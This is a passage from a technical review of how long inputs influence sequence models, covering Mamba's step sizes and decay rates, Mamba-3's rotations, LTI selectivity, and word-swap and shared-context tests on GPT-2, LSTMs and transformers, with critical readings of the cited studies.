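Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, describe the running sum of step sizes as an accumulated time in which the mode decays at a constant rate. The response is therefore still exponential in accumulated time, but the text determines how fast that time passes. Soydan, Bessa and colleagues (2026), in *TIDES*, caution that accumulated time need not match physical time. Mamba's step size is a learned gate, so when data has irregular timestamps, the true gap between observations can affect the step size only if it is supplied as an extra input.

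A large step also writes strongly. Humphries and Midgley study a version of Mamba that solves the continuous equation exactly over each step while holding the input constant. For a mode with decay rate λ, it can be written as a weighted average:

h_t = e^(−λΔ_t) h_(t−1) + (1 − e^(−λΔ_t)) c_t

where c_t = B_t x_t / λ is the value at which the state would settle if the same token kept arriving. With λ = 1, a step size of 0.01 gives the new value a weight of 1%, and a step size of 3 gives it 95%. A single number therefore controls how much the mode forgets and how much it takes in.

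### Rates in the weights, rates on a text, and the effect of an edit

Three quantities can all pass for the timescale of a Mamba layer:

- The intrinsic rates are the entries of A with the sign reversed. They are fixed by training, but they have no value in tokens until a text supplies the step sizes.
- The frozen time constant at a token is 1/(λΔ_t). Adding λΔ over a passage gives the effective decay across it.
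- The effect of an edit is the change in the output when someone actually changes an input. This also changes the coefficients.

The last two can differ in both size and sign. For example, suppose the exact update has λ = 1 and B = 1, the state is 10, and the step size is 0.01 when the input is 0. Raising the input to 0.1 with the coefficients frozen makes the next state 0.001 higher than it would be with zero input. If the new input also raises the step size to 0.02, the next state is 0.097 lower instead, because the faster forgetting outweighs the extra input. The real effect is 97 times as large as the frozen one.

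For a small change, the derivative shows both effects:

dh_t/dx_t = (1 − e^(−Δ_t)) + (x_t − h_(t−1)) e^(−Δ_t) dΔ_t/dx_t

The frozen map contains only the first term. The second term is large when the state is far from the new input, which is when forgetting matters. In a stack of layers, an edit also changes the inputs to later layers at later tokens, and therefore those layers' coefficients.

Chae (2026), in *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures*, measured intrinsic decay rates from about 10⁻⁵ to beyond 10⁴ in Mamba-370M. Multiplying these by the step sizes in layer 24 of 48, on sequences of up to 512 tokens, gave effective rates from about 10⁻⁷ to beyond 10⁴. Layers therefore have a very wide range of decay rates available, and small step sizes extend it toward slower decay.

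A histogram of effective rates still can't show how long information lasts in the state. In the hundred-token example, 99 of the 100 entries would correspond to a time constant of 100 tokens, even though the remaining token erases most of the state. Finding how long information lasts requires adding up each mode's rates along the text. The histogram also counts every mode equally, whether or not B writes to it and C reads from it.

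Chae's main claim concerns a different spectrum, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of a whole Mamba block. For an eigenvalue ζ, Chae defines a relaxation rate −ln|ζ| and finds that the density of slow rates follows a power law with an exponent near −0.17. For Pythia-410M, a transformer, the exponent is about −0.1. Chae interprets both exponents as signs of long memory that fades roughly as 1/t.

The eigenvalues cannot support this interpretation. No token affects the block's output at an earlier position, so the Jacobian is block triangular. Its eigenvalues therefore come only from its diagonal blocks, which relate each token's output to the same token's input, and not from the off-diagonal blocks, which carry information between tokens. Chae proves this in an appendix and acknowledges that the off-diagonal blocks remain important for propagation. The rates are also per layer, not per token,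 and the 1/t curve describes applying one block repeatedly, whereas the model applies each block once.

The similarity between the two architectures is also weak evidence. Both add each block's output to its input, which tends to place eigenvalues near 1. If the eigenvalues' magnitudes are spread smoothly around 1, the density of rates near zero will be almost flat, with an exponent close to zero, regardless of how the model uses past inputs.

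### Primacy and recency

Products of transitions are more informative about memory. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon Mamba 7B and Mamba 1.4B lists of 8 to 128 made-up facts, such as "Mike likes Sara", then asked for the object of one fact. They used 50 lists for each position tested. Accuracy was highest for facts near the beginning (primacy) and the end (recency) and lowest for those in the middle.

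Higher accuracy on recent facts fits the formula for g(t, s), because those facts have passed through fewer transitions. When Airlangga and colleagues put random tokens between the list and the question, accuracy fell at all positions, especially for the most recent facts.

To explain primacy, they multiplied each channel's transitions from the second token to the end of the list. The product is the fraction of the first token's trace that survives in each of the channel's state variables. They classed a channel as long-term memory if more than 70% of its state variables kept at least 70% of that trace. To keep that much, a state variable needs an average time constant of at least 2.8 times the length of the list. In the 7B model, these channels were concentrated in certain layers, especially layer 17.

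Airlangga and colleagues then set the transitions of these channels to zero at the first fact, in the three layers with the most such channels. Recall of the first fact dropped sharply. Doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect. In the 1.4B model, a similar intervention also reduced recall of the first fact, though less clearly on lists of 32 facts, where that recall was already poor.

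The intervention is valuable because a channel can retain information without the model using it. A channel whose step size is always near zero, for example, keeps its state almost perfectly but writes almost nothing to it. The random control is less informative than it looks because most random channels would have lost the start of the list anyway, so erasing it from them should not matter. Long-memory channels that hold other information would have been a better comparison. The channels were also selected using a single input, and another text could produce different step sizes and a different selection.

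Recall of facts in the middle of the list was worse when every fact used the same verb than when the verbs varied. Airlangga and colleagues attribute this to the step size, and their abstract links repetition to more forgetting, but their evidence is inconsistent. In a separate test with 64-token sequences, repeating a token more often lowered the average step size, which should slow forgetting. Sequences without repetition had the largest step sizes and the strongest contributions from early tokens. A larger step size strengthens writing as well as speeding up forgetting, which might reconcile some of these results, but the test did not separate the two effects.

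### How far can a changed input move the state?

An edit can change the step size at every position. Humphries and Midgley prove that, for one mode of the exact update, the edit's accumulated effect stays bounded however long the text is.

Compare an original run with a changed one. Suppose that their step sizes differ by at most a factor e^ρ at every token, that their values of c_t differ by at most η, and that in the changed run both c_t and the starting state lie between −M and M. If both runs start from the same state, the gap between them never exceeds

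E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

The proof depends on measuring the change in step size as a ratio. If a step size changes by a factor of at most e^ρ, the fraction of the old state that survives changes by at most e^ρ − 1 times the weight 1 − e^(−λΔ_t) that the update gives to new input. Substituting this into the update gives

gap_t ≤ e^(−λΔ_t) gap_(t−1) + (1 − e^(−λΔ_t)) E

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the previous gap and E, so a gap that starts at zero can never exceed E. A token with a tiny step size removes almost none of the earlier error, but adds almost none either. An earlier bound by Cao and colleagues, which measured the change in step size as a difference, grows in proportion to the length of the text unless the step size has a positive minimum.

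With M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.1, the new bound is 0.21. Humphries and Midgley also construct runs whose gap comes arbitrarily close to η + 2M tanh(ρ/2), which is 0.10 here, so any bound based only on M, η and ρ must be at least about half as large as the new one.

The result goes further than a proof by Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, which Humphries and Midgley cite. That proof shows that the largest Lyapunov exponent of Mamba's recurrence is never positive when Δ, B and C keep their original values, so it covers only the frozen map.

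The guarantee for a whole block is too loose to serve as a measurement. Humphries and Midgley trained small two-block models on one day of stock-market orders and searched for the most disruptive small changes to each block's input. Their block bound, which holds for every possible input, was between 306,000 and 3.2 million times the largest effect they found. For very small changes around a known input, a local bound was at most 12.7 times that effect. The theorem applies to Mamba's released code only if the step size is capped, and it does not cover Mamba-3, whose transitions rotate the state.

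### Is Mamba-3 an oscillator?

Liang and Song (2026), in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, compare each rotating pair to a weight on a spring with friction. Call the pair H and P, and suppose that it decays at rate a and turns at ν radians per unit time:

H′ = −aH − νP

P′ = νH − aP

Differentiating the first equation gives H″ = −aH′ − νP′. Replacing P′ with the second equation, and νP with −H′ − aH from the first, gives

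H″ + 2aH′ + (a² + ν²)H = 0

Engineers write the equation for a damped spring as H″ + 2ζω_0 H′ + ω_0² H = 0, where ω_0 is the frequency without friction and ζ is the damping ratio. Matching the terms gives ω_0 = √(a² + ν²) and

ζ = a / √(a² + ν²)

A system with a damping ratio ζ below 1 is underdamped, so it oscillates as it decays. At ζ = 1 (critical damping) or above (overdamping), it does not oscillate. If a pair's size is multiplied by α and the pair turns by θ radians over one token, then a = −ln α/Δ and ν = θ/Δ, so Δ cancels in ζ. For example, a pair that keeps 90% of its size and turns by 0.5 radians per token has a damping ratio of 0.21.

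Any nonzero rotation with decay makes ζ less than 1, so Mamba-3's design makes it underdamped. The derivation also holds only within one step, while the coefficients are fixed. The next token may rotate the pair by a different amount or in the opposite direction, so the pair has no lasting frequency to mark on a Bode plot.

Liang and Song's experiments test whether the rotations are useful. In the parity task, a model reads zeros and ones and has to report whether the number of ones is odd. Mod 3 asks for a running total modulo 3, and the third task is arithmetic without brackets. The overdamped and critically damped versions keep the coupled pairs but replace the complex eigenvalues with real ones. Scores are scaled so that guessing gives about zero:

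| Model | Parity | Mod 3 | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 (underdamped) | 100% | 95.3% | 95.7% |
| Critically damped | 3.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Overdamped | 3.3% | 0.6% | 81.6% |
| Mamba-3 with fixed rotation | 4.1% | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 3.0% | 0.8% | 49.0% |
| Mamba-2 | 3.9% | 0.0% | 36.8% |

Parity, which is whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, shows why the rotation has to depend on the input. Lahoti and colleagues give the solution h_t = R(πx_t) h_(t−1), where R(πx_t) rotates the state by πx_t radians. Each 1 turns the state halfway round, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. If the first component of the state starts at 1, the string 1, 0, 1, 1 takes it through −1, −1, 1 and −1, and the final −1 means the number of 1s is odd. A fixed rotation turns the state by the same angle for a 0 as for a 1, so the total angle depends only on the number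 of tokens. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 can only multiply the old state by positive numbers, so they cannot flip its sign.

A single real state variable could track parity if its transition could be negative, because a half turn is multiplication by −1. Counting modulo 3 does need complex eigenvalues, because it requires turns of 120 degrees. On the arithmetic task, the overdamped version scored 81.6% without oscillation, so rotation is only part of what that task requires.

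Averaging the impulse response over many inputs can make a system that has memory appear to have none. In the parity solution, the starting state's influence on a later state is +1 if the number of ones between them is even and −1 if it is odd. Over random strings in which zeros and ones are equally likely, this influence averages to zero after a single token, although it never weakens in any individual string.

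### Removing the rotations from language models

Liang and Song also changed the angles in pretrained Mamba-3 models with 1.5 billion parameters and measured perplexity on books from the PG-19 collection. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens among which a model is undecided, so lower is better. These are the results for the standard model at three lengths of text:

| Change | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
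|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 21.4 | 20.6 |
| Decay factors shuffled | 114.5 | 126.5 | 125.3 |
| Angles shuffled between pairs | 50.2 | 96.1 | 149.4 |
| Angles set to zero | 68.0 | 285.7 | 851.5 |
| Angles reversed | 152.3 | 597.9 | 1,526.5 |

In the standard model, changing the angles did more damage on longer texts, while the damage from shuffling the decay factors hardly grew with length. The angles also mattered more than the decay factors in a variant that processes several inputs at once, but there the damage depended less on length.

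One reason may be that rotation keeps new information from always adding to the state in the same direction. With the rotation angles set to zero, the average cosine similarity between the old state and the incoming update rose from 0.29 to 0.47 at 64,000 tokens, and the typical size of the state rose from 7.6 to 9.4.

Reading from the state also depends on the rotation angles. The influence of token s on the output at token t includes the factor C_t · (R_t … R_(s+1)) B_s, so the total rotation between the two tokens helps determine whether information written at s can be read at t. In the usual implementation, the model applies accumulated rotations to B and C instead of rotating the state. Removing these rotations from B alone over the last 100 tokens raised the standard model's perplexity to 186, and removing them from C alone raised it to 251. Removing them from both raised it only to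 43, because writing and reading then matched again over those tokens.

In another test, zeroing the angles in groups of neighbouring layers greatly reduced accuracy at predicting the last words of LAMBADA passages, which depend on context. It had little effect on recall of facts, such as how two named things are related.

A trained model can depend on a component that a model trained without it would not need, so Liang and Song also trained models from scratch with and without rotation. The models had 187 or 444 million parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of web text in passages of 2,000 tokens. At both sizes, rotation lowered perplexity on books longer than the training passages. The models trained without rotation remained stable on long texts, whereas removing the angles after training had caused a collapse.

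On LongBench-E, a set of tasks with long documents, the smaller model scored 9.53 with rotation and 9.76 without. The larger model scored 13.22 with rotation and 10.61 without. All of its gain came from the five few-shot learning and coding tasks. Its total on the other eight tasks was slightly lower with rotation, and it did worse on both synthetic tasks. Because only two model sizes were tested and the scores were so low, there is only modest evidence that rotation generally helps models use long contexts.

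### Can an LTI model be selective?

In the original Mamba paper, Gu and Dao justified the input-dependent coefficients by arguing that an LTI system cannot select inputs by their content. Its impulse response weights inputs by age alone. A model that has to copy a few data tokens scattered among random numbers of blanks cannot locate them all with a fixed set of delays.

Casti, Baggio and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric SSMs with LTI Dynamics for Selective Sequence Modeling*, reply that this overlooks the token vectors. An LTI system with several inputs has a matrix of weights for each delay, and that matrix can map one vector to a nonzero output and another to zero. Their example is a system with three state variables and two token vectors, one for data and one for blanks. With their printed numbers, the data vector contributes 0.50 to the next output and the blank vector contributes 0.005,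 which is zero apart from rounding. They also describe the output as zero whenever the previous token was blank, but with their matrices, about half of the response to a data vector would carry over to the following step.

An LTI layer can keep a blank from adding anything to its state, but it still multiplies the state by the same matrix A at every token. A data token's contribution to the state therefore depends on how many blanks follow it. Mamba can give the blanks a step size near zero, which leaves the state almost unchanged however many there are. An LTI layer also responds to a given token in the same way in every context.

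Casti and colleagues' full model, the Geometric SSM, gets around these limits with a gate on its output:

y_(t+1) = (1 − s_t) y_t + s_t ỹ_t

An LTI system produces the candidate output ỹ_t. A second LTI system, followed by a sigmoid, produces s_t, which lies between 0 and 1. The trainable systems are LTI, but the complete model is not, because the gate multiplies the old output by a number that depends on the input. The update is the same kind of weighted average as Mamba's.

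The Geometric SSM did very well on small tests. In one, a model had to recall which token had followed an earlier appearance of a trigger. After training on sequences of 16 tokens, the Geometric SSM, with about 50 parameters, scored at least 99% at every length up to 1,024 tokens. A one-layer selective model with about 700 parameters scored 34% at 128 tokens. When the trigger was four tokens long, the selective model scored 20%, while the Geometric SSM again exceeded 99%.

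Casti and colleagues attribute the second failure to the selective model choosing its coefficients from the current token alone. The part they tested does work this way, but a full Mamba block first applies a short convolution, typically four tokens wide, so its coefficients can depend on as many tokens as the trigger contained. They also mention that Gu and Dao's two-layer model, with about 74,000 parameters, solved the single-token version perfectly. On handwritten digits presented one pixel at a time, Casti and colleagues' selective model scored 11%, about the same as guessing, which suggests that its training had failed.

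Soydan and colleagues, by contrast, provide evidence in favour of input-dependent dynamics. In their test, a glow moving along a row of 40 detectors fades at one of three rates, depending on which zone it is in, and its rate changes when it crosses into a new zone. S5, which is LTI, could not reproduce the three rates with its fixed linear readout. A simplified Mamba could, but its decay rates drifted when the time between observations fell outside the range used in training. Their own model, TIDES, handled both problems by making the decay rates in A depend on the input and keeping Δ equal to the real time gap. The test favours input-dependent decay by design, but the Geometric SSM's output gate also makes its rate of forgetting change with the input.

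## How long does one word keep influencing a language model?

In a pulse test, we run a language model on a text, change one word, run the model again and record how its activity differs. This doesn't require the model's equations, so it works for a transformer, which has no transition matrices to multiply, as well as for an LSTM or Mamba.

### Swapping one word

Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, ran this test on every unit of the smallest GPT-2, an early transformer with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. They removed the punctuation and capitalization from 600-word passages of the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American prose. They then replaced one word at a time with one of the five alternatives that another language model predicted were most likely.

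Let a_t be a unit's activity at word t, and let a*_t be its activity when the word at position s has been swapped. The unit's integration window is

θ(d) = the average of |a_(s+d) − a*_(s+d)|

over many passages and swaps, where d is the distance in words. They divided each window by its value at distance zero.

In an LTI system, the change at distance d would be g_d times the difference between the two words' embeddings, so θ(d) would show how the size of the impulse response varies with distance. In a nonlinear model, θ(d) measures the effect of full-sized, plausible edits, which can differ from the effect of a tiny disturbance.

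Of the seven formulas that Skrill and Norman-Haignere tried, a mixture of a power law and an exponential fitted best in every layer:

θ(d)/θ(0) ≈ c (d + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c) e^(−bd)

Here c is the power law's share at distance zero, and a and b set how fast the two parts fall. In GPT-2, the medians across units changed with depth in ways that all lengthen the window:

| Parameter | Earlier layer | Later layer |
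|---|---|---|
| c | 0.108 (layer 1) | 0.274 (layer 11) |
| a | 1.022 (layer 3) | 0.512 (layer 12) |
| b | 4.386 (layer 2) | 0.697 (layer 6) |

With c = 0.25, a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, which are close to the later values, the curve is:

| Distance in words | Power-law part | Exponential part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.372 | 0.549 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.092 | 0.217 |
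| 10 | 0.075 | 0.001 | 0.076 |
| 100 | 0.025 | below 10⁻³⁰ | 0.025 |

At the next word, the swap has 55% of its initial effect. A hundred words later it has 2.5%, all of it from the power-law part.

In the early layers, the exponential part may not describe memory. With b = 4.386, it falls to 1.2% of its initial size after one word, so it is nearly just a spike at distance zero. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, which gives a word a direct path to the activity at its own position. This path resembles the skip path D in S4 and would produce the same spike. By layer 6, about half of the exponential part remains after one word, so it describes a short decay there.

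The mixture was also the best fit for LLaMA, a larger transformer, where the change with depth came mainly from c. RoBERTa, which reads in both directions, had symmetric windows with similar trends. In an untrained GPT-2, the windows were flat apart from the spike at zero, so the model must learn to give distant words less influence.

Theory partly explains the flat windows. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) assumes that an untrained transformer's queries match every key equally well, so position i gives a weight of 1/i to itself and to each earlier position. If M is the matrix of these weights, and each layer mixes a share α of attention with a share 1 − α of its own input, the influence of every token on every other after H layers is ((1 − α)I + αM)^H. For one layer, the window is flat except for a spike at lag zero. More layers favour the earliest tokens. With two layers, α = 0.5 and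 600 tokens, the first token has about 4.5 times the influence of the next-to-last. The flat measured windows therefore suggest that attention contributes only a small share of each layer's output before training.

### A decay without a time constant

No single time constant can describe power-law decay, because a power law shrinks by a smaller fraction with each word, while an exponential always shrinks by the same fraction. For example, the function (d + 1)^(−1/2), where d is the distance in words, falls to 37% of its initial value in about six words. From distance 100, it takes another 645 words to fall to 37% of its value there.

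The total influence of distant words also depends on how far back we count. Skrill and Norman-Haignere report that, in GPT-2's last layer, the power-law part of the window has 20 times the total of the exponential part. But when a is 1 or less, the power law's sum grows without limit as the text gets longer. In the example above, the power-law total is about 3 times the exponential total over 100 words and 8 times over 600.

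A linear system can imitate a power law by combining many modes, even though each mode decays exponentially. For example, seven modes can have time constants of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 words, with weights that start at 1 and halve from each mode to the next. Their sum is 0.62 at distance 4, 0.30 at distance 16 and 0.14 at distance 64. It roughly halves whenever the distance quadruples, just as d^(−1/2) does. The formulas that did worse than the mixture included a sum of two exponentials, but no sum of more than two.

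Averaging over texts can have the same effect. Suppose a word's influence decays exponentially in every text, but at a different rate in each. The average is then a sum of exponentials, and its decay slows with distance because the influence that remains comes mostly from the texts where it decays slowly. The shape of an average window is therefore weak evidence about how influence decays in any one text.

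The wider windows of later layers also do not imply that their units are slower. If two copies of the 0.9 system run in series, the response to a pulse is (k + 1) × 0.9^k. It rises to 3.9 before it decays and takes 34 steps to fall below its initial size, although each copy has a time constant of 9.5 steps. *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* (Sarkar and Howard, 2026) reports a similar effect in a trained network whose layers all had the same set of time constants. The network learned an artificial language in which three letters made a word and three words made a sentence. Sarkar and Howard scrambled the input in blocks of different lengths and found the block length at which each layer's response lost half its correlation with the response to the original input. This length grew exponentially with depth.

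### What absolute values and averages hide

Taking absolute values before averaging keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling, which would hide a memory like the one in Mamba-3's parity task.

An integration window doesn't include the sign of a word's effect. The impulse responses 0.9^k and (−0.9)^k have identical windows, but the first system has a gain of 10 for a constant input and 0.53 for an input that changes sign at every step, while the second has these gains reversed. We therefore can't calculate a frequency response from an integration window. We also can't add two windows to predict the effect of changing two words, because their effects may cancel.

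Averaging over texts also hides how much the influence varies from one text to another. At distance 100, the example curve has a value of 0.025. That could mean a change of 0.025 in every text, or a change of 1 in one text out of forty and none in the others. The second pattern is plausible if the model uses a distant word only when the current word makes it relevant. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to report the spread of the changes as well as their average.

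Finally, a change in activity does not always affect the model's output. A swap that slightly disturbs thousands of units produces a long window even if the predictions stay the same.

### Windows that follow sentences

Skrill and Norman-Haignere tested for time invariance with sequences of five unrelated 12-word sentences, again without punctuation. They calculated Θ(t, s), the average change at position t after a swap at position s. If only distance mattered, Θ(t, s) would equal Θ(t − 1, s − 1), because the positions in each pair are the same distance apart.

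In GPT-2's early layers, neighboring words had nearly equal effects at the same distance, wherever they appeared in the text. In later layers, their effects differed where a sentence began. For example, the first word of a sentence had a larger effect three words later than the last word of the previous sentence had at the same distance. Only the first word was in the same sentence as the position where its effect was measured. The median difference at sentence boundaries rose from 0.003 in layer 1 to 0.074 in layer 12. LLaMA and RoBERTa showed a similar rise, and an untrained GPT-2 showed almost none.

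These results rule out time invariance. When the sentences had 8 or 36 words instead of 12, the boundary effect moved to the new boundaries. This also rules out a linear time-varying system whose coefficients change at position 13 of every text, where the second sentence originally began. The response depends on the words that the model reads, so the model's later layers are not linear in their input.

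The effect also appeared in natural paragraphs but was somewhat smaller, perhaps because consecutive sentences there are related. Paragraph boundaries had no greater effect than sentence boundaries. Skrill and Norman-Haignere had ChatGPT write the texts for that comparison, and the topic did not always change clearly between paragraphs, so they could have missed a real difference.

### The same words after different contexts

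A second kind of test runs the model on two texts that are entirely different up to some point and identical after it. The longer the model's activity differs between the two runs once the words are the same, the longer it retains the earlier context.

In an LTI system, superposition relates this test to the pulse test. Let δ_0 be the difference between the two inputs at the last word that differs, δ_(−1) the difference one word earlier, and so on. After t shared words, the outputs differ by

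g_t δ_0 + g_(t+1) δ_(−1) + g_(t+2) δ_(−2) + …

If every difference is 1, this equals g_t + g_(t+1) + g_(t+2) + …, the tail of the summed impulse response. For the 0.9 system, the tail is 10 × 0.9^t, which has the same time constant as the pulse response.

With several modes, the two tests can give very different results. Suppose the impulse response is 0.5^k + 0.1 × 0.99^k. After a single pulse, the response falls below half its initial size in two steps. The summed tail takes 51 steps to halve, because the slow mode accumulates so much of the earlier context. If the differences are instead random and independent, they partly cancel, and the expected squared gap is the summed tail of the squared impulse response. The typical gap then halves in three steps, but 29% of the initial gap remains after 50 steps.

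Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, measured how long earlier text influences an LSTM with two layers of 650 units. They cut 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* at ", and" and replaced the first part of each with each of 30 random passages from the novel in turn. The original and altered versions therefore shared the same words after the cut. For each unit in the upper layer, they counted how many of these shared words it took for the difference in activity between the versions to fall to half its maximum. About 70% of the 635 units they could measure took less than three words, and about 13% took more than seven. A unit known from earlier work to track syntax took about seven.

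As the example shows, a half-maximum measure can miss a slow mode, so the 70% may include units that keep a weak trace for much longer. The fits also covered only 25 shared words, and some units still differed strongly after more than 20, so these figures are better for ranking units than for setting a limit on the network's memory.

When a full stop replaced the ", and", most units' timescales dropped to nearly zero. The LSTM, like the later layers of GPT-2, responded to sentence boundaries. To test whether the network uses its long memories, Chien and colleagues also silenced two groups of slow units. Silencing one group reduced accuracy in general, while silencing the other reduced it only for the last words of sentences, where the most context has accumulated.

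Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, applies the shared-input test to transformers. Two different prompts are followed by the same continuation, and after t tokens the difference between the model's hidden states (the vectors it computes at each position) is roughly proportional to t^(−α). Beyond the first layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones. If an LTI system's impulse response falls as d^(−a), both tests would give the same exponent for a short prompt followed by a long continuation. GPT-2's last-layer exponent of 0.51 therefore agrees reasonably well with Xiang's range for trained models, although neither the model nor the test is LTI.

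Part of this decay can occur without any forgetting. Suppose a model averages all the tokens so far, y_t = (x_1 + … + x_t)/t. At any given position, all earlier tokens have the same weight, so the curve looking back is flat. But if we follow one token forward, its weight falls as 1/t because the average includes more and more tokens. In an LTI system, both views would give the same curve. Xiang tested whether this dilution matters by adding a bias to the attention scores that cancelled it, and early in training the decay stopped.

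Xiang also proves, under conditions that include bounded attention scores, that the difference is at most of order P(log t)^(L−1)/t for a prompt of P tokens and a model with L layers. The prompt's effect must therefore eventually vanish, but the bound is of little use for texts of ordinary length, because with 12 layers (log t)^11/t keeps growing until t is about 60,000.

The theorem holds only when the continuation is fixed. In ordinary use, a different prompt leads the model to write different words, which then affect what it writes next. Word-swap tests on a fixed text also miss this indirect influence.

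### From activity to predictions

*Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers* (Liu and Ding, 2025) also keeps the recent words and alters the earlier ones, but it measures the effect on the predicted next word. Liu and Ding leave the last 1 to 20 words of a 100-word input intact and remove the rest, shuffle them or replace them with random words. They then compare the model's prediction with its prediction from the full text, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

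In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss from altering earlier words fell roughly as a power law as the window of unaltered recent words grew. It dropped sharply once the window included the whole current sentence. This happened in both English and Chinese, but not in an untrained GPT-2. A hundred people who continued Chinese texts showed a weaker effect, and their loss fell sharply one word before the window reached the sentence boundary.

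The boundary effect nearly disappeared when Liu and Ding deleted the last punctuation mark before the prediction. When they instead replaced the nouns and verbs to make the sentences meaningless, the effect weakened but remained. They conclude that the models detect sentence boundaries mainly through punctuation.

This seems to conflict with the boundary effect that Skrill and Norman-Haignere found in text without punctuation. The two tests measure different things, since activity can change at a boundary without much effect on the next word. The texts also differed. Skrill and Norman-Haignere's main test joined unrelated sentences, so the change of subject marked each boundary. Liu and Ding deleted one mark from a text that kept the others, and after punctuated sentences, a model may treat a missing full stop as a sign that the sentence continues. Separating these explanations would require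 running both measurements on the same texts.

The effect of smaller boundaries depended on the language. A comma followed by a conjunction had a clear effect in Chinese for both models, but in English it was weak in Qwen2.5 and absent in GPT-2. Liu and Ding suggest that a Chinese comma more often comes before a complete sentence.

Much of what distant text contributes comes from its vocabulary, which reveals the topic regardless of word order. In *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, Barenholtz (2026) isolates the contribution that depends on order by measuring how much each extra token of context at distance d lowers perplexity, then subtracting the reduction when the same context is scrambled. In ten collections of text and speech from six language families, this difference fell approximately as 1/d, with a mean exponent of 1.04, between 10 and nearly 1,000 tokens.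 A power law fitted better than an exponential in all ten.

With an exponent of exactly 1, the tokens 10 to 100 back have the same total influence as those 100 to 1,000 back, because there are ten times as many of the distant tokens and each has a tenth of the influence on average. This balance is only approximate, but when Barenholtz measured log-probability instead of perplexity, the mean exponent was 1.18, so each tenfold band contributes about two-thirds as much as the next closer one.

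The scrambled baseline was essential because raw perplexity followed an apparent power law, with slopes of about −1.3, even on random sequences with no long-range structure. The order-specific measure was near zero on these sequences. A straight line on a log-log plot can therefore come from how a model uses any kind of context.

Barenholtz attributes the 1/d law to language rather than to the models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave similar results, and the same procedure found no clean power law in DNA or proteins. But both language models are transformers, and Barenholtz notes that a test on a different architecture, such as a state-space model, is still needed.

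### Equal evidence, unequal weights

With ordinary text, nobody knows how much weight each word should have. *Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) uses a task where the correct weights are known. A model receives one letter per conversational turn and must report which of two target letters appeared more often, so an ideal counter gives every letter the same weight.

For each letter, let x_i be +1 for one target, −1 for the other and 0 for anything else. Xue and colleagues fit

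y = b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_T x_T

where y is the model's final preference between the two targets, b is a constant and T is the number of letters. The weights w_i form an integration kernel. Unlike a word-swap window, a kernel keeps the sign of each effect.

Across seven models, direct answers gave a little extra weight to the first letters, hardly any to the middle and a lot to the last few. Mamba showed a similar preference for both ends when recalling lists of facts. On average, the models gave the correct answer a probability close to chance. When the same models could write out their reasoning first, accuracy improved and the weights became almost equal. In the examples that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went back through the letters and wrote down running counts, which the final answer could use. An early letter can thus regain its influence when the model writes it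 out again.

The last letters' extra weight in direct answers looks like forgetting, but the kernel can't establish that. Xue and colleagues illustrate the problem with a leaky accumulator, a running total that loses a fixed fraction of itself at each step. Evidence that arrives at time t affects the total at time T by

w(t) e^(−(T−t)/τ)

where w(t) is the weight on arrival and τ is the time constant. The kernel gives only this product. If a system weights every letter equally and keeps 90% of its total at each step, its kernel has the same shape as that of a system that forgets nothing but gives each new letter 11% more weight than the last.

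Stopping the same sequence at different points could separate forgetting from rising input weights. The tenth letter's influence on the total should shrink as more letters arrive if there is forgetting, but stay the same if there are only rising input weights. This test works only if the weights don't depend on the planned length, and in this experiment the models received the length at the start.

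Over ten games in one conversation, with feedback after each, the models gave the last letter even more weight and became more confident but less accurate. The largest model used 12 billion parameters per token, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

### Decay measured in layers

Some tests track a disturbance through a network's layers rather than along the text. In *Relevant and Irrelevant*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) trained six-layer networks, with and without attention, to fill in missing tokens in sequences from a Markov chain. This is a random process in which each token's probabilities depend only on the token before. They controlled how long the chain's correlations lasted. After training, they disturbed the first token along one eigenvector of the chain's transition matrix and fitted an exponential to the resulting change at that position across the layers.

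These are the decay lengths they list for the chain with long correlations:

| Correlation length of the disturbed mode (tokens) | Without attention (layers) | With attention (layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.73 | 2.18 | 6.84 |
| 4.70 | 2.16 | 3.95 |
| 2.52 | 2.32 | 6.21 |
| 0.83 | 2.10 | 4.21 |
| 0.50 | 1.78 | 6.58 |
| 0.26 | no reliable fit | 1.27 |

Haggi-Mani and Rish conclude that the transformer preserves the chain's slow modes and suppresses its fast ones. The table supports this only weakly, because a mode with a correlation length of half a token lasted almost as long as the slowest mode, and the wide range of the transformer's values depends heavily on the last row. The evidence is stronger that disturbances generally lasted longer with attention.

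For a chain with short correlations, the order reversed, and disturbances decayed faster with attention than without it in every mode where both fits were reliable. In one mode, they decayed in 0.95 layers rather than 2.22. The previous token in that chain hardly helps to predict the next, so preserving the details of the input does little to improve the network's predictions. The same architecture can therefore prolong or shorten a disturbance, depending on its training data.

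With only six layers and 15 modes, the fits are uncertain. Each disturbance also excites a mixture of the network's own eigenmodes, as Haggi-Mani and Rish acknowledge. They measured the change only at the disturbed token, so the results can't show how long a disturbance affects later tokens.

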